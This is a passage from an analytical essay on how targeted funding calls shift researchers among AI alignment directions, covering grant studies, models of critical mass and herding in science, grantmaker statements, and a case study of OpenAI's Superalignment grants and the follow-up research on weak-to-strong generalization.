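| Madsen and Nielsen, UK | Holders of open grants | Change from the scientist's own past topics, using only papers from the grant for the "during" period | Extra shift of 0.084 during the grant and 0.021 after it |
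| RoRI, Norway and Switzerland | Holders of open grants | Change in topics across all the scientist's papers | No clear difference |
| Popp and colleagues, US energy research | Similar scientists | Closeness to the topic of the grant | Funded scientists moved closer, most of all under ARPA-E |

The choice of comparison group could explain much of the disagreement, and the results from Norway and the United States could both be right. Any new grant, targeted or open, lets a scientist start something new. If scientists typically shift by 10 points over a few years without a new grant and by 30 points with one, then targeted grantees will have shifted as much as open grantees but 20 points more than scientists without a new grant.

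Where scientists go also matters. Targeted and open grants might move them equally far from their past work, but the open grantees will scatter across many topics while the targeted ones head for the same few. A study that measures only distance would find no difference, even though one direction had gained many people. Popp and colleagues measured movement toward the sponsor's topic, which is more relevant to whether a program has crowded a direction.

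Another difference is which papers are counted. A scientist might publish ten papers during a grant, of which three acknowledge it and are about the sponsor's topic. She seems to have switched completely if only those three are counted, but she has moved 30% of her work if all ten are. The 30% figure is better for estimating overshoot, because the promoted direction has gained about a third of a researcher.

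These studies do little to test whether calls create fashions among people who don't win the money. The Swedish study of applicants found that losers shifted as much as winners, so comparing winners with similar scientists may pick up the effect of applying, or of already being interested, as well as the effect of the money. A call that made its topic fashionable could have moved both winners and open grantees, so comparing the two could miss that effect. The Swedish comparison with non-applicants has the same weakness. RoRI's *Research funding landscape analysis* lists such spillovers into open programs and national trends among its project's research questions.

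### From biomedicine to alignment

Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Thinking Machines offers alignment researchers up to half that in computing credits, and a project may need much less. Someone who runs experiments on language models can often try another topic after a few weeks of reading, using a rented computer and many of the same tools. She can also see whether she likes it before giving up her current work. The fourfold estimate probably greatly overstates the money needed to get her to switch topics.

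Other obstacles to changing topic are harder to reduce. A researcher who switches has to learn which problems are worth working on, find people who can judge her work and start again with less of a reputation. Some alignment problems require a lot of mathematics. If Wentworth is right that the hardest ones need roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist, no amount of computing credits will let most people switch to them within weeks. A sponsor could therefore offer the same grants in two areas and attract too many researchers to the one open to anyone who can train a model, but too few to the one that takes years of preparation.

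The researchers are different too. The main UK sample included only scientists with at least six papers, two each from before, during and after the grant. Many people in alignment have published fewer. The field has grown so fast that a large share of its researchers must be fairly new, and a fellow choosing a first topic has more in common with the doctoral students in energy research than with an established biologist.

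This also makes it hard to predict what they will do when a grant ends. The British scientists could return to old topics, where they often had colleagues and a reputation. A newcomer whose first alignment grant was for a sponsor's favorite topic has no earlier alignment work to go back to. She might stay with that topic, move to the topic of the next funding call, or leave the field. Experienced researchers who switched easily could switch back just as easily, so a surge of them might not last long after the funding ends.

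The most serious problem with the argument that calls move few people is that a small fraction of a large pool can be a lot of people. Myers counts about 140,000 scientists who could have answered an NIH call. If one in 1,800 responds, that is nearly 80 applicants. That many would hardly affect biomedicine as a whole, but Gavin estimates that only 80 people were working on the most ambitious kind of mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and he guesses 10 for control evaluations. Not all applicants become full-time researchers on the topic, and an alignment call may get a different response rate. But machine learning has far more researchers than any one direction in alignment, so a call could attract too many people even if almost everyone who read it ignored it.

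### What data on alignment grantees would show

A study could start with the Alignment Project's first round, because UK AISI knows who applied, who made the shortlist and who won. The 41 shortlisted proposals that it didn't fund are especially useful, since their authors probably resemble the winners more than the other applicants do. The study could follow both groups for several years after the grants end and compare all their work with the text of the call. The comparison would need to include preprints, blog posts and code, because much alignment work never appears in a journal.

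A study like this would also need information on what applicants were working on before the call, including unpublished projects. UK AISI could ask for this on the application form, along with what applicants would work on if their proposals failed. Applicants have reasons to slant their answers, so UK AISI would have to withhold the answers from reviewers. Early drafts or dated code would help to check them.

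One round has too few applicants to settle the question. With 60 winners and 41 shortlisted losers, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations. The extra shift during targeted grants in the UK was about 0.24 standard deviations, and an 80% chance of detecting that would require roughly 270 people in each group. Adjusting for people's earlier work would reduce that number, but funders would probably still have to combine several rounds or programs. Choosing by lottery among proposals that reviewers rated about equally would also make the comparison fairer, because winners and losers would differ only by luck.

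Even a perfect comparison of winning and losing applicants would measure only the effect of the money. To find out whether the call itself drew people in, a study would also need to follow machine-learning researchers who never applied, and check whether more of them took up the topics in the call than similar topics it left out. If the winners drifted away after their grants, the program would have had little lasting effect on the direction it promoted, unless non-applicants kept arriving. A study of grantees alone would miss those arrivals, making it look as if the program had failed to move anyone for long.

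## The view that a surge is the critical mass a direction needs

A funding call that draws a crowd may be working as intended. On this view, critics of fashions mistake what it takes to start a research direction for waste. A direction needs a critical mass of researchers, below which it yields little because it lacks people, tools and reviewers. Five researchers working on a new problem have hardly anyone to check their results, maintain their software or review their papers, so the next five may add more than the first five did.

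Suppose software takes one researcher six months to build and saves each of her colleagues a month. It isn't worth building in a direction with five people, where it saves four months of work, but it is in a direction with 40, where it saves 39. A journal also needs reviewers who understand the methods and haven't worked with the authors, and it may not find any if only two laboratories use those methods. Replication requires someone outside the original group with the right skills and some spare time. The number of pairs of people who could check each other's work grows roughly with the square of the number of researchers, from 10 pairs among five people to 190 among 20.

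New directions also need people to try things that fail. If each idea has a 5% chance of working, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and 40 attempts have an 87% chance. Most of those 40 attempts will look like waste afterwards. This supports having many researchers, but it doesn't show that a direction needs a critical mass, because each attempt adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The argument also assumes that people try different ideas and hear about each other's failures.

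### How increasing returns change the verdict

In the earlier example of two equally important directions, each added researcher contributed less than the one before. Suppose instead that a direction with *n* researchers yields *n*²/(*n*² + 40²), where 1 is the upper limit.

| Researchers | Total yield | Yield per head | Added by the next researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.0031 | 0.0066 |
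| 20 | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.0161 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.0125 | 0.0123 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.0039 |

Yield per researcher peaks at 40 researchers. A funder that stops at 20 for fear of starting a fashion gets a fifth less per researcher than one that lets the number reach 40. It gets the same yield per researcher as a funder that lets the number reach 80, but only a quarter of the total.

In a small field, concentrating on one direction can be the best choice. If 40 researchers have two directions that both follow this curve, putting everyone in one direction yields 0.5, while splitting them evenly yields 0.4. The even split becomes better once the field has about 57 researchers. Concentrating on one topic could therefore be right at first and become a mistake as the field grows.

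Increasing returns can also make the usual test of overshoot misleading. That test compares how much value the next researcher would add in each direction. Suppose one direction has 5 researchers and the other has 60. The next researcher would add 0.0066 in the small one and 0.0070 in the large one, so by this test the small direction already has too many people. Yet moving 20 people into it from the large one would raise the total yield from 0.71 to 0.78. Below about 23 researchers, each newcomer adds more than the last, so a funder has to consider what a whole group would add.

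Even so, not every surge is worthwhile. Eighty people in one direction yield 0.8, but 40 in each of two directions yield 1.0. Whether a surge is worthwhile also depends heavily on the 40 in the formula, which is invented. If it were 10, 20 researchers would already yield 0.8, and the next 60 would add less than 0.2 in total. Gavin guessed that ten people were working on control evaluations in 2023. That would be the most productive size per head if the number in the formula were 10, but far below it if the number were 40. Nobody has measured this number for any direction in alignment, so calling a surge either critical mass or a fad relies on a guess.

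### Why a few people may not be enough to start

Philosophers of science have studied how a community should divide its researchers among competing approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use them. Only the models would have worked, so the chemists never find the answer.

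Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A chemist's chance of winning is the chance that her method works divided by the number of people using it. Once enough chemists use X-rays, she has a better chance of winning with the models, even though they are less likely to work. Selfish chemists can therefore divide themselves between the methods more sensibly than chemists who each pick the method most likely to work.

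This can fail if a method needs a critical mass, which Kitcher represents with an S-shaped curve much like the one above. Suppose there are 90 chemists, all using X-rays. X-rays have a 60% chance of working and models have a 30% chance, but each method needs 20 people to reach that chance. At most one of the two methods can work. Each chemist now has a 0.67% chance of the prize. A lone chemist who switched to models would have a 0.22% chance, so nobody switches. If four switch together, each has a 0.78% chance, and others will follow until 30 are building models. The chance that someone finds the structure then rises from 60% to 90%.

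Kitcher says that several people need to "jump ship together", and suggests that a laboratory director could take her graduate students along. A funding call could do the same for people who have never met, because each applicant can expect others to join. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a surge. By the same reasoning, a small program could be worse than none, since it might persuade two or three people to move and leave them with too few colleagues to make progress.

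The same example is less reassuring about when a surge should stop. Twenty chemists are enough for each of the two methods, so 50 of the 90 add nothing. They stay because the model includes no other problem for them to work on. Kitcher acknowledges that researchers also have to be divided among fields, and that difficulty retraining may prevent this. A funder worried about overshoot mainly needs to know what those 50 people could be doing elsewhere.

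### Whether credit thins out a crowd

If researchers compete for credit, a crowded direction should become less attractive and some of them should leave. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that science's practice of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps spread researchers efficiently across research programs. He thinks this works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. That condition fits a race to find a molecule's structure better than it fits a new alignment direction, where a second team that gets the same result has replicated it, and replication is one of the reasons the direction needs many researchers.

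Supporters of surges could use Strevens's argument to say that overshoot will correct itself. But *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) also examines how the system can leave one research program with far too many people. Credit might also be a weaker deterrent than his theory requires. Stein's MIT economics thesis (2021) reports that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.5% less likely to publish than the winners and received 20% fewer citations, and that being beaten had only modest effects on academic careers. Researchers who can lose a crowded race and still get most of the citations have little reason to look for a less crowded one.

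The models are also fragile. Kitcher's chemists know each method's chance of success for any number of chemists using it, which he admits is an idealization. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) ran simulations with weaker versions of assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and found that the outcome can reverse. Alignment funders therefore shouldn't count on competition for credit to bring a direction to the right size. The argument that researchers may need to switch to a method together is safer, because it assumes only that the method is nearly useless to one person and useful to several.

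### Settling on an answer too soon

A community that gets its numbers right can still settle on the wrong method. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with simulated researchers who choose between a familiar method and a new one. Each uses whichever method she thinks is better, sees how often it succeeds, shares the results with some of the others and updates her beliefs. The researchers get evidence about the new method only when someone uses it, so if a run of bad luck puts everyone off, nobody collects the evidence that would change their minds.

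The researchers in Zollman's model share their actual results, unlike people in an informational cascade, but they can still reach the wrong conclusion. He found that communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed faster but were more often mistaken, because an unlucky result reached the whole community at once. In sparser networks, a few researchers who hadn't seen that result kept testing the new method.

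His real-world example is the peptic ulcer. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it.

This seems to count against surges, since a popular funding call gets many people talking about the same early results. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that the danger is mostly confined to small communities with little data and methods that are hard to tell apart. In Zollman's version, the familiar method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers, the advantage of sparse networks disappeared once the new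 method succeeded 52.5% of the time.

Larger communities did well even in the hard case. With 100 researchers who all saw each other's results, the community settled on the better method 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. When each researcher saw the results of only two neighbors, the community chose the better method every time but took 1,977 rounds. More people collect more data, so one unlucky result matters less. This supports the view that a new direction needs many researchers, and suggests that small groups, such as a group of ten, are more likely to give up too early.

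A surge helps only if the newcomers try different things. In the simulations, researchers start with different beliefs, and some of them test each method. A call that brings in 100 people to use one technique produces no evidence about the alternatives. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that including some researchers who are stubborn or like to explore is a better remedy than keeping researchers apart. A sponsor could pay a few people to stay with the unfashionable approach, but they shouldn't stay forever. Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that measures that keep a community diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

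Rosenstock and colleagues also warn that nobody knows which settings, or even which model, match real communities. The simulations show how having more researchers could help, but they are weaker evidence that alignment needs more.

### What grantmakers say is in short supply

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in alignment, says that the field has too few people. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), better AI models made experimental safety research easier in early 2025, and the main obstacle shifted from a lack of useful approaches to a lack of money and talent. The 2025 call was part of the response and helped raise the organization's spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

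Coefficient Giving also says it lacks staff to investigate grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of its AI teams, wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit unused for another year. Later in 2026, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

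The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to Muehlhauser, doubted that evaluation is so hard. He named five organizations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser answered that an organization might be able to use more money well without meeting Coefficient Giving's bar, or might be waiting in the queue. He added that his team spends much of its time identifying gaps and finding founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

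Neither kind of shortage shows that a particular direction is below critical mass. A funder can have too few staff to read proposals even when half the proposals are on the same overcrowded topic. The statements also come from an organization that is trying to recruit, although it knows better than almost anyone else who is asking for money.

Some months before the 2025 call, Peter Favaloro, who works on technical safety grants at the organization, wrote that his team was somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects it had found that were ready to start. This complicates the grantmakers' account, because a shortage of good projects can be a reason not to recruit more people. If a topic has ten good problems and 30 people working on them, another 30 will either duplicate that work or take on worse problems. They will also need supervision from the few people who could otherwise be finding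 better problems.

The usual reply is that researchers create projects as well as use them up. Someone has to spend months on a new topic before she can say which questions are worth asking, so good proposals may be scarce only because too few people have done this. Coefficient Giving's favorite example of an early bet that grew is the alignment training program MATS, which began as a side project with five fellows and a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. It now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of that success must come from selection, since MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and many of the people it accepts might have entered the field anyway.

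The reply is convincing for a topic that few people have explored, but weaker when a topic already has many researchers and the proposals are still poor. Coefficient Giving's recent experience partly supports the objection. Muehlhauser wrote that his organization hadn't received good applications for some important gaps, and that it had closed a call for proposals so that staff could look for founders instead. Attracting more applicants was apparently not the best way to fill those gaps.

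Funders could use their own records to test whether a topic has room for more researchers. Suppose a call triples the number of applications on the topic from 100 to 300. If the number of excellent ones rises from 10 to 30, there is still room. If it rises only to 12, the topic is probably short of good problems or good supervisors, and a bigger call would mostly attract people who couldn't contribute much to it.

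### Telling waste from critical mass afterwards

Once a surge has passed, the tools it produced are some of the best evidence of its value. If a direction needed many researchers partly to make shared software and datasets worthwhile, other groups should still be using those tools a few years later, ideally on questions the original sponsor didn't fund. Citations are a poor measure of this because people cite papers whose code they have never run. If every group built its own version of the same tool, the direction gained little from having so many people.

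Replications are informative too, including those that fail. A direction with 80 researchers should have had enough people to check its most important results. Thirty groups that run nearly the same experiment without knowing about each other haven't deliberately checked anything, though comparing their results might still be useful. Published accounts of ideas that didn't work are also informative, because one can save dozens of people from repeating a failure that may take each of them several months.

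If a researcher leaves a direction after two years and uses what she learned on a more important problem, counting only those who stayed would understate what the surge achieved. The figure for MATS alumni is encouraging but doesn't show whether they still use the methods they trained in. A fair test would compare the skills participants use in their new work with those of similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. If both groups ended up in similar jobs with similar skills, the program added little.

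A direction that never grew is harder to judge. If it had 15 researchers and few results, it might have been a good idea that fell short of critical mass or a bad idea that nobody should have worked on. Both would leave behind unused tools and disappointed researchers, so supporters can always say that the direction needed more people. Sponsors could make that excuse harder to use by writing down, before the call goes out, how many researchers they think the direction needs and what those researchers should have produced by the time it reaches that number.

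## What followed the Superalignment grants on weak-to-strong generalization

On 14 December 2023, OpenAI published a paper introducing a research direction called weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one. The same day, it released the code and announced $10 million in grants, with the new direction first on the list of topics. It is fairly easy to find out whether other researchers then took up the direction, but much harder to tell whether the grants were the reason, because the paper and code came out at the same time.

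### The experiment

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future system wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably check whether it was safe to run. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a version of this problem using existing models, with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the future system.

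The researchers first trained a small language model, the weak teacher, on a task using the correct answers. They then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. Next, they trained a much larger model, the strong student, on these labels instead of the correct answers. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. That copy's score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

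The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The measure is less reliable when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. If the ceiling were only 64%, a two-point change in the student's score would move the PGR by 0.5.

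Burns and colleagues saw reasons to expect either result. The student might copy the teacher's mistakes, since it is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels. But a large model has already learned a lot from the text it was first trained on, so the labels might only need to indicate which task to do.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. Stronger models trained on weaker models' labels outperformed those weaker models in nearly every setting, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

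| Task | PGR when the student simply trains on the teacher's labels | Effect of the most successful simple fix |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80%, with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size helped, especially with large students |
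| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on chatbot conversations, without the ratings, added roughly 10–20 points |

The language questions all had two possible answers, and the chess puzzles required the best next move. In reward modeling, a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers people will prefer, and companies use those predictions to train the chatbot. The results were worst on reward modeling, the task closest to real alignment work, and none of the fixes worked on every task.

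Burns and colleagues wrote of the students' success, "It is not obvious why this should happen at all." With unlimited data, a student trained this way should copy its teacher perfectly. In practice, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

The paper also listed open questions for other researchers to work on, such as which kinds of teacher error matter most and whether anyone can predict a student's accuracy without knowing the correct answers. It also described ways the experiment might be too optimistic. Future models may be much better at imitating human mistakes than today's large models are at imitating the mistakes of small models. Today's models were also trained on examples of people doing many of the test tasks well, while a superhuman system may have no examples of superhuman work to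 learn from.

### The grants

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced the program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A commenter on Yadav's post about it on the Effective Altruism Forum said that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organization. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people new to it.

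The grant call listed weak-to-strong generalization, then interpretability and scalable oversight (methods that help people judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are). It also mentioned honesty, robustness to attack and several other topics. In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the post that introduced the paper, OpenAI said it was especially excited to support work related to weak-to-strong generalization.

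OpenAI had planned to steer researchers more narrowly. A few days before the launch, in the talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns (2023) promised more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the topic over the following year, and $7 million in grants for alignment more broadly. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants program. It therefore favored weak-to-strong generalization in the final call without promising it a set share of the money.

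The grant conditions were light. OpenAI asked grantees for a brief email each quarter and expected them to make their results public when the grant ended. It also promised them a Slack workspace shared with its own researchers and said it planned to hold office hours.

Applications closed on 18 February 2024. The call had spread beyond computer science to Northwestern University's School of Communication, which had posted it. *Research Highlight*, a profile from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), reports that 2,700 people applied and 50 received funding, or about one in 54. If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million on those 50 awards, the average was $200,000.

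OpenAI seems never to have published a list of winners or their topics, whereas UK AISI announced all 60 grantees from the Alignment Project's first round. It isn't clear how many of OpenAI's 50 winners worked on weak-to-strong generalization, but at least one grant went to the topic. According to TTIC's profile, Zhiyuan Li of TTIC and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University won a grant in April 2024 to develop a theory of why weak-to-strong generalization happens.

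### Was there a surge?

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "surge" of research after the original paper. Its literature review cites 30 follow-up papers, 9 from 2024, 20 from 2025 and 1 from 2026. About half are learning theory, which uses mathematics to explain when and why training works. The paper itself adds to that theory and tests hundreds of partly trained language models to find out when weak-to-strong generalization emerges.

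The list is incomplete. It leaves out, for instance, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a leading language-processing conference. The increase from 9 papers to 20 also depends partly on how the papers are dated. Yao and colleagues date a paper by Wu and Sahai to 2025, while *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) dates it to 2024. Yao and colleagues' own paper came out in May 2026, so the single paper listed for that year doesn't show that interest had faded.

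Papers with "weak-to-strong generalization" in their titles appeared in every half-year from early 2024 to early 2026. One of the first, *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), found that a student model trained directly on a weaker teacher's labels learns to copy the teacher's mistakes, and developed a way to refine the labels instead. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (December 2024) examined which kinds of training data help a student surpass its teacher.

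Several papers in 2025 dealt with details of the training method. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* and *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* examined how to measure the mismatch between the student's answers and the teacher's labels that training tries to reduce. *Limitations of refinement methods* argued that refining the labels still falls short of what is possible, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* proposed another method in October.

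Nobody seems to have published a half-yearly count of arXiv papers that use the phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" in their titles or abstracts. Such a count would be easy to produce and would measure the surge better than one team's reading list, although it would miss related work under other names, such as "easy-to-hard generalization".

Even on a generous estimate, weak-to-strong generalization was a small part of AI safety research in 2025. Yao and colleagues date 20 papers to that year, which would be about 0.5% of the 3,813 AI safety papers found in the keyword count of arXiv preprints. If their list missed four out of every five papers, the share would be about 2.6%. By comparison, the companion search found 657 papers on mechanistic interpretability that year.

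Estimates of the number of researchers also suggest that weak-to-strong generalization is a small research direction. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that 10–50 full-time researchers worked on it and listed five of their outputs. The 2025 edition's entry, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, estimated 2–20 researchers and listed four outputs. The ranges overlap, so the number of researchers may not have fallen.

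The estimates of 20 papers a year and a workforce of 2–20 people can both be right. If each paper took four people two months of full-time work, 20 papers would take 160 person-months, or about 13 people working for a year. Many authors probably spend most of their time on other subjects. The Shallow Review also selects outputs from an AI safety perspective, so it may leave out people who think of themselves as learning theorists.

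There was a surge, in the sense that a newly named direction attracted dozens of papers within about two years. But it took up little of the field's effort, and its size alone doesn't suggest that it drew too many researchers. Even a direction this small could have too many if it had few problems worth solving, and judging that depends on the quality of the work.

### Did the grants cause it?

The earliest papers probably didn't depend on grant money. Li and Arora received their award in April 2024, and Charikar and colleagues (2024) submitted *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to arXiv on 24 May. A few weeks is very little time to do and write up this kind of research, so the work had most likely begun before OpenAI chose its winners. But the call for grant applications had been public for five months when the paper was submitted, and could have influenced people who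 were never paid.

The grants could have had more effect later. If a third of the 50 awards went to weak-to-strong generalization and each led to one paper, that would be about 17 papers, more than half as many as Yao and colleagues cite. OpenAI expected grantees to make their results public, and one-year fellowships awarded in spring 2024 would have ended in spring 2025, so papers dated 2025 would fit that timing. But if only three awards went to the topic, the grants could account for very few of the papers.

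Counting the follow-up papers that acknowledge a Superalignment grant would narrow this down. Nobody seems to have done so, though checking 30 papers would take an afternoon. The count would still miss people the call influenced but OpenAI didn't fund. OpenAI turned down about 2,650 applicants. If one in ten had proposed work on weak-to-strong generalization, and one in ten of those did it anyway, the call would have brought in about 26 people. That is more than the Shallow Review's highest estimate for 2025, though each might have spent only a few weeks on the topic. Such an effect is plausible because unsuccessful applicants in the Swedish study of funding calls moved toward the sponsor's topic about as much as the winners did.

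The paper itself might have attracted most of these researchers without any grants. In his talk, Burns gave five reasons to work on the problem: it needs little computing, resembles ordinary machine-learning research, interests even people who don't care about alignment, has plenty of easy gains left and is important. Only the last reason depends on concern about superhuman AI. Most of the others are similar to the package that Fujimura found behind the oncogene bandwagon.

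The experiment is easy to repeat. It works with any pair of models, one stronger than the other, and doesn't require human raters, so a student can get results in days. OpenAI's code made it easier. SourcePulse's *weak-to-strong* records about 2,500 stars for the code on GitHub, a software-sharing site. A star takes one click and may mean only that someone wanted to find the page again, so the count is better evidence of attention than of research.

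Many researchers could also start working on weak-to-strong generalization without learning a new field. Machine-learning researchers had spent years on training with unreliable labels and on having one model teach another, and Burns and colleagues expected many of the existing methods to carry over. Some of the surge may therefore be old work under a new name, and that part would owe little to the grants or the paper.

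The large share of theory suggests that the puzzle was part of the attraction. Theorists don't need OpenAI's code, and many can work with little computing. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a model's internal representations to predict, without labels, how well weak supervision will work. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh and colleagues, 2025), published at the conference NeurIPS, explains why a student can first correct its teacher's errors and later get worse with too much training. Both address the question that Burns and colleagues found surprising. But Li and Arora's grant was for theory too, so a theoretical paper might not have appeared without the program.

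OpenAI's prestige probably helped too. It was the best-known AI company in the world, and the same experiment from an unknown laboratory might have found far fewer readers. A recording of Burns and Izmailov's talk on OpenAI's forum, *Weak to Strong Generalization* (2024), has drawn about 20,000 views. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024. New papers kept appearing long afterward, so the research didn't depend on the team's continuing support. Money also came from outside OpenAI. According to its page *Grantmaking*, the research organization FAR.AI funded Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, to use weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess and Go.

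The paper and the ease of following it up probably explain more of the surge than the grant money does. The first theoretical work appeared too soon after the awards to have depended much on them, and the topic had nearly everything that makes one easy to join. It is harder to judge how much the grant call influenced people who read it but won nothing. That effect could be larger than the effect of the money, but it would be hard to tell apart from the effect of the paper, since most people who read one would have heard about the other.

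### What would separate the causes

The call also named interpretability and scalable oversight. Researchers in those areas could apply for the same grants and had the same endorsement from OpenAI, but the call came with no new paper in either area that offered a simple experiment and free code. If the call was the main cause of the growth in weak-to-strong research, both areas should also have gained more researchers than their earlier growth would predict. The extra growth should be largely confined to weak-to-strong generalization if the paper was the main cause.

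The comparison should use numbers of papers or people rather than growth rates, because a research direction that starts near zero can grow tenfold by adding a handful of papers. An extra 20 papers in 2025 would have doubled the output that Yao and colleagues list for weak-to-strong generalization, but would have added only 3% to mechanistic interpretability, too little to notice. So the call may have helped mechanistic interpretability even though that direction grew slightly more slowly than the field.

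OpenAI also didn't promote the three topics equally. It put weak-to-strong generalization first and said it was especially keen to fund that work, so the call could still have caused a larger surge there. Other funders were supporting interpretability at the same time, which makes its expected growth hard to estimate. A researcher could partly deal with this by comparing each topic's growth relative to the number of Superalignment grants it received, if OpenAI released those numbers.

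To separate the effect of the grants from that of OpenAI's prestige, one could compare the weak-to-strong paper with OpenAI's other safety papers that came with code but no grants. If those papers attracted about as many follow-ups, the Superalignment program probably added little. They would need to be about as easy to build on, since other researchers may lack the computing power to repeat some of OpenAI's work.

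OpenAI's 2,700 applications would be the most useful evidence. They would show how many people proposed work on weak-to-strong generalization. A researcher could then check which of those people had worked on similar problems before December 2023 and which published on the topic afterwards. The same check on people who cited the paper but never applied would give a rough idea of how many would have joined without the program. Applicants were probably already more interested in the topic, so the difference between the two groups would tend to overstate the effect of the call. If the difference were still small, that would be good evidence that the paper had attracted people on its own.

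## Whether the weak-to-strong work was worth the attention

The surge in weak-to-strong research was too large only if the researchers who wrote the later papers could have done more good elsewhere. Judging this requires knowing what the papers added and what these researchers would otherwise have worked on.

The original experiment left open why a student that copies its teacher can outdo it, and its results on reward modeling were poor. Later researchers explained much of why the student can do better, but they were slower to develop reliable methods.

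### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose the correct answers lie on a straight line and the student can only fit straight lines. The teacher's labels follow a wavy line that is also too high. When the student fits the closest straight line to those labels, it smooths out the waves, but its line is still too high. If the waves account for 16 units of the teacher's squared error and the height for 9, the teacher's error is 25 and the student's is 9. The squared difference between the student and the teacher is 16, which equals the reduction in error.

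Charikar and colleagues proved more generally that the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two, which they call the misfit. Their proof assumes that the student can represent the correct answer and finds the closest match to the teacher's labels. It also assumes that if the student can learn two functions, it can learn any average of them, which is true when developers train only a model's last linear layer. In their experiments, the student's error was lower than the teacher's by almost exactly the misfit.

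Anyone can measure the misfit without knowing the correct answers, so the theorem partly answers one of the original paper's open questions, whether we can predict a student's performance without those answers. The theorem applied only to tasks where the answer is a number, but *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended it to choosing between categories, which is closer to what the original experiment tested.

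Disagreement is a good sign only if the assumptions hold, because a student can also disagree with its teacher when it is worse. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) derived a looser bound in which disagreement adds to the possible error. Under that bound, the student's error in the straight-line example could be as high as 81. Developers would still need some correct answers to tell whether a student has corrected its teacher or gone wrong.

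*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* looked for an explanation in the training data. For example, a teacher might judge film reviews by obvious words such as "awful" and miss sarcasm. It would still correctly label sarcastic reviews that also contain an obvious word. A stronger student can learn from those labels that sarcasm goes with bad reviews, and then correctly label sarcastic reviews with no obvious words, which the teacher would get wrong.

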